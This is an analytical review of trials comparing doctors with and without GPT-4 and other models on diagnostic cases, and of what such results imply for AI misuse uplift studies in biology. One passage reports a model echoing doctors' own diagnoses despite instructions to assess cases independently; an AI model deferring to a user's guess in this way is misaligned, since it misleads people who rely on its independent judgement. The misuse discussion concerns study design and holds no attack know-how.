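Doctors may recognise a good diagnosis more often than the public, but they also have their own opinions to defend. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

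Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the uplift was 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, about 16 points higher than the doctors who used it. The model-alone score came from only three runs through the six cases. The difference between GPT-4 alone and the doctors without it was statistically significant, but the interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

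Commentators have often attributed this result to doctors trusting their first impressions over the model. Another possible explanation is that the doctors wrote poor prompts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation. Goh and colleagues had saved transcripts from 22 of the 25 doctors who had GPT-4. If graders had marked the model's replies in those transcripts, high marks would have suggested that the doctors overrode good answers, and low marks that they wrote poor prompts.

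Other trials suggest that doctors do accept good advice when they see it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions and diagnosed them again. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The second look alone may have helped a little, and the study could not measure this because no group diagnosed the cases twice without a model. But gains of about 25 points suggest that doctors don't generally reject advice, at least on rare diseases, where they may have had few firm opinions.

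Medical students gained even more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which 68 students diagnosed joint and immune diseases. Students with a model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Overriding the model is therefore a reasonable explanation for why people who already do well, like Goh's doctors, score below it, but a weaker one for people who know enough to describe a case but not to solve it.

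### Writing the answer down

None of these trials directly tested whether people lose marks by copying or summarising a good reply badly, but the marking in two of them makes it likely. Bean and colleagues asked participants to name every condition they considered relevant, counted an answer as correct if any of them matched, and did not penalise wrong guesses. A participant who copied out every condition the model suggested would have scored about 69%, twice what participants scored. Some of the loss that looks like bad judgement may come from short answers.

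In Goh's trial, doctors could earn marks for each piece of evidence they listed for or against a diagnosis, and they spent a median of under nine minutes per case. A doctor who agreed with GPT-4 but noted only the main points would score lower than GPT-4, which can write a full answer in seconds. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the interval (0.7 to 2.8) is too wide to show that they did any better.

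Misuse studies that mark long written plans for completeness have the same problem. Researchers could measure it by asking participants which of the model's replies they meant to follow, then having graders mark both that reply and the participant's version.

### Different prompts, tools and scoring

Goh and colleagues also suggested that GPT-4's sensitivity to how people phrase a request could explain their result. They had refined the prompt for the model-alone runs over several rounds, while the doctors had to write their own. Nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used it at most once before.

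*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the same cases and marking scheme with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case. The model gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. One group consulted the model from the start, and the other first answered without it.

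Doctors who started with the model scored 85%. Those who first worked without it scored 75%, almost the same as the unassisted doctors in Goh's trial, and 82% after seeing its advice. The paper gives the model-alone score as 90% in one place and 87% in another, so the assisted doctors scored 2 to 8 points below the model, depending on the group and the figure used. Neither group differed significantly from the model alone.

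This model-alone arm was unusually well matched. Everett and colleagues took it from the model's first replies in the doctors' own sessions, so the model, prompt and case text were the same. The trial is also good evidence that most of the 16-point shortfall in Goh's trial was avoidable, but it changed several things at once. Doctors pasted in complete cases, the model had better instructions, and its replies had much the same layout as the answer form. The doctors were also more experienced with generative AI, which only 6 of the 70 had never used. Any of these changes could account for the improvement.

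When doctors consulted the model after making their own diagnoses, those diagnoses could influence its assessment, a problem that a model-alone test would not detect. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to assess each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it often failed to do so. The model's assessment included all three of the doctor's original diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% where it had not. A user who includes a wrong guess in the question may therefore get that guess back. Still, the marks for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors consulted the model.

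Training is another possible remedy. The Pakistani university LUMS reports a trial in which 58 doctors took a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to spot its mistakes. Doctors with GPT-4o then scored 71%, and doctors with ordinary online resources scored 43%. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training increased the 28-point uplift. The doctors without GPT-4o also scored far lower than those in Goh's trial, which left more room for improvement. Overall, GPT-4o alone still outscored the doctors using it, although the doctors did better in 31% of cases.

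A model can also improve people's scores without a redesigned tool or a course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 American doctors answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients, and those with ordinary ChatGPT scored higher than those without it.

The scoring probably exaggerates the largest shortfall in Bean's trial, which was at least 60 points for naming conditions. A model that lists many conditions has more chances to match the doctors' list than a person who names one or two. The question about the level of care allowed only one choice. On that question, the models alone averaged 56.3% and participants using them scored under 44.2%, a shortfall of at least 12 points. For Llama 3, this difference was not statistically significant.

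### Simulated users

If most of the shortfall comes from conversation, a second model playing the user might reproduce it cheaply. Bean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge who asked the three models for help. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both far higher than the rates for real participants.

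Simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. For the level of care, the relationship was weak, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong, while real people vary much more.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had more success by training the simulator on real conversations. The study collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two models to answer 396 general-knowledge and reasoning questions, and found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict its users' accuracy. Training a simulated user on part of this data raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by more than 20 points on unseen questions. A similar simulator for biology would need conversations with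 real novices, which Active Site and Zhang and colleagues have already collected.

### From patients to attackers

Leaving information out of prompts probably explains little of why novices score below the model on written biology questions, because they can paste in the whole question. It matters much more in a laboratory, where a novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to tell the model, just as a patient may not know which symptoms are important.

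The trouble users have choosing between replies should carry over more fully, since it arises whenever the model knows more than the user. But the averages from the meta-analyses apply better to some misuse tests than others. About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from decision tasks, which resemble biology questions with a fixed set of options. Writing an attack plan or a protocol is a creation task, for which that analysis found no significant loss. Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview fits this distinction, as biologists who used the model to write virus protocols did about as well as the model alone.

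The negative uplift in Bean's trial is a poor guide to misuse. The public can look up common illnesses on a reliable website written for them, but nobody maintains an equivalent for building weapons. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained a great deal from models on virology questions. The medical trials also provide no evidence about refusals, which slowed participants in several misuse studies.

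Study participants differ most from people planning an attack in motivation and practice. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to consider two imaginary illnesses. Someone planning an attack might spend weeks with a model, ask the same question in ten ways and learn which kinds of reply tend to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies were not designed to help people learn. Studies that told participants how well they had done showed somewhat better performance by people and AI together, though the evidence was tentative.

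People need feedback to learn to spot a model's mistakes. Hackers get it immediately because an attack either works or fails, while people working in a laboratory may wait days for it. Someone writing a plan for a biological attack may get none until they try to carry it out, so weeks of practice could make them faster and more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.
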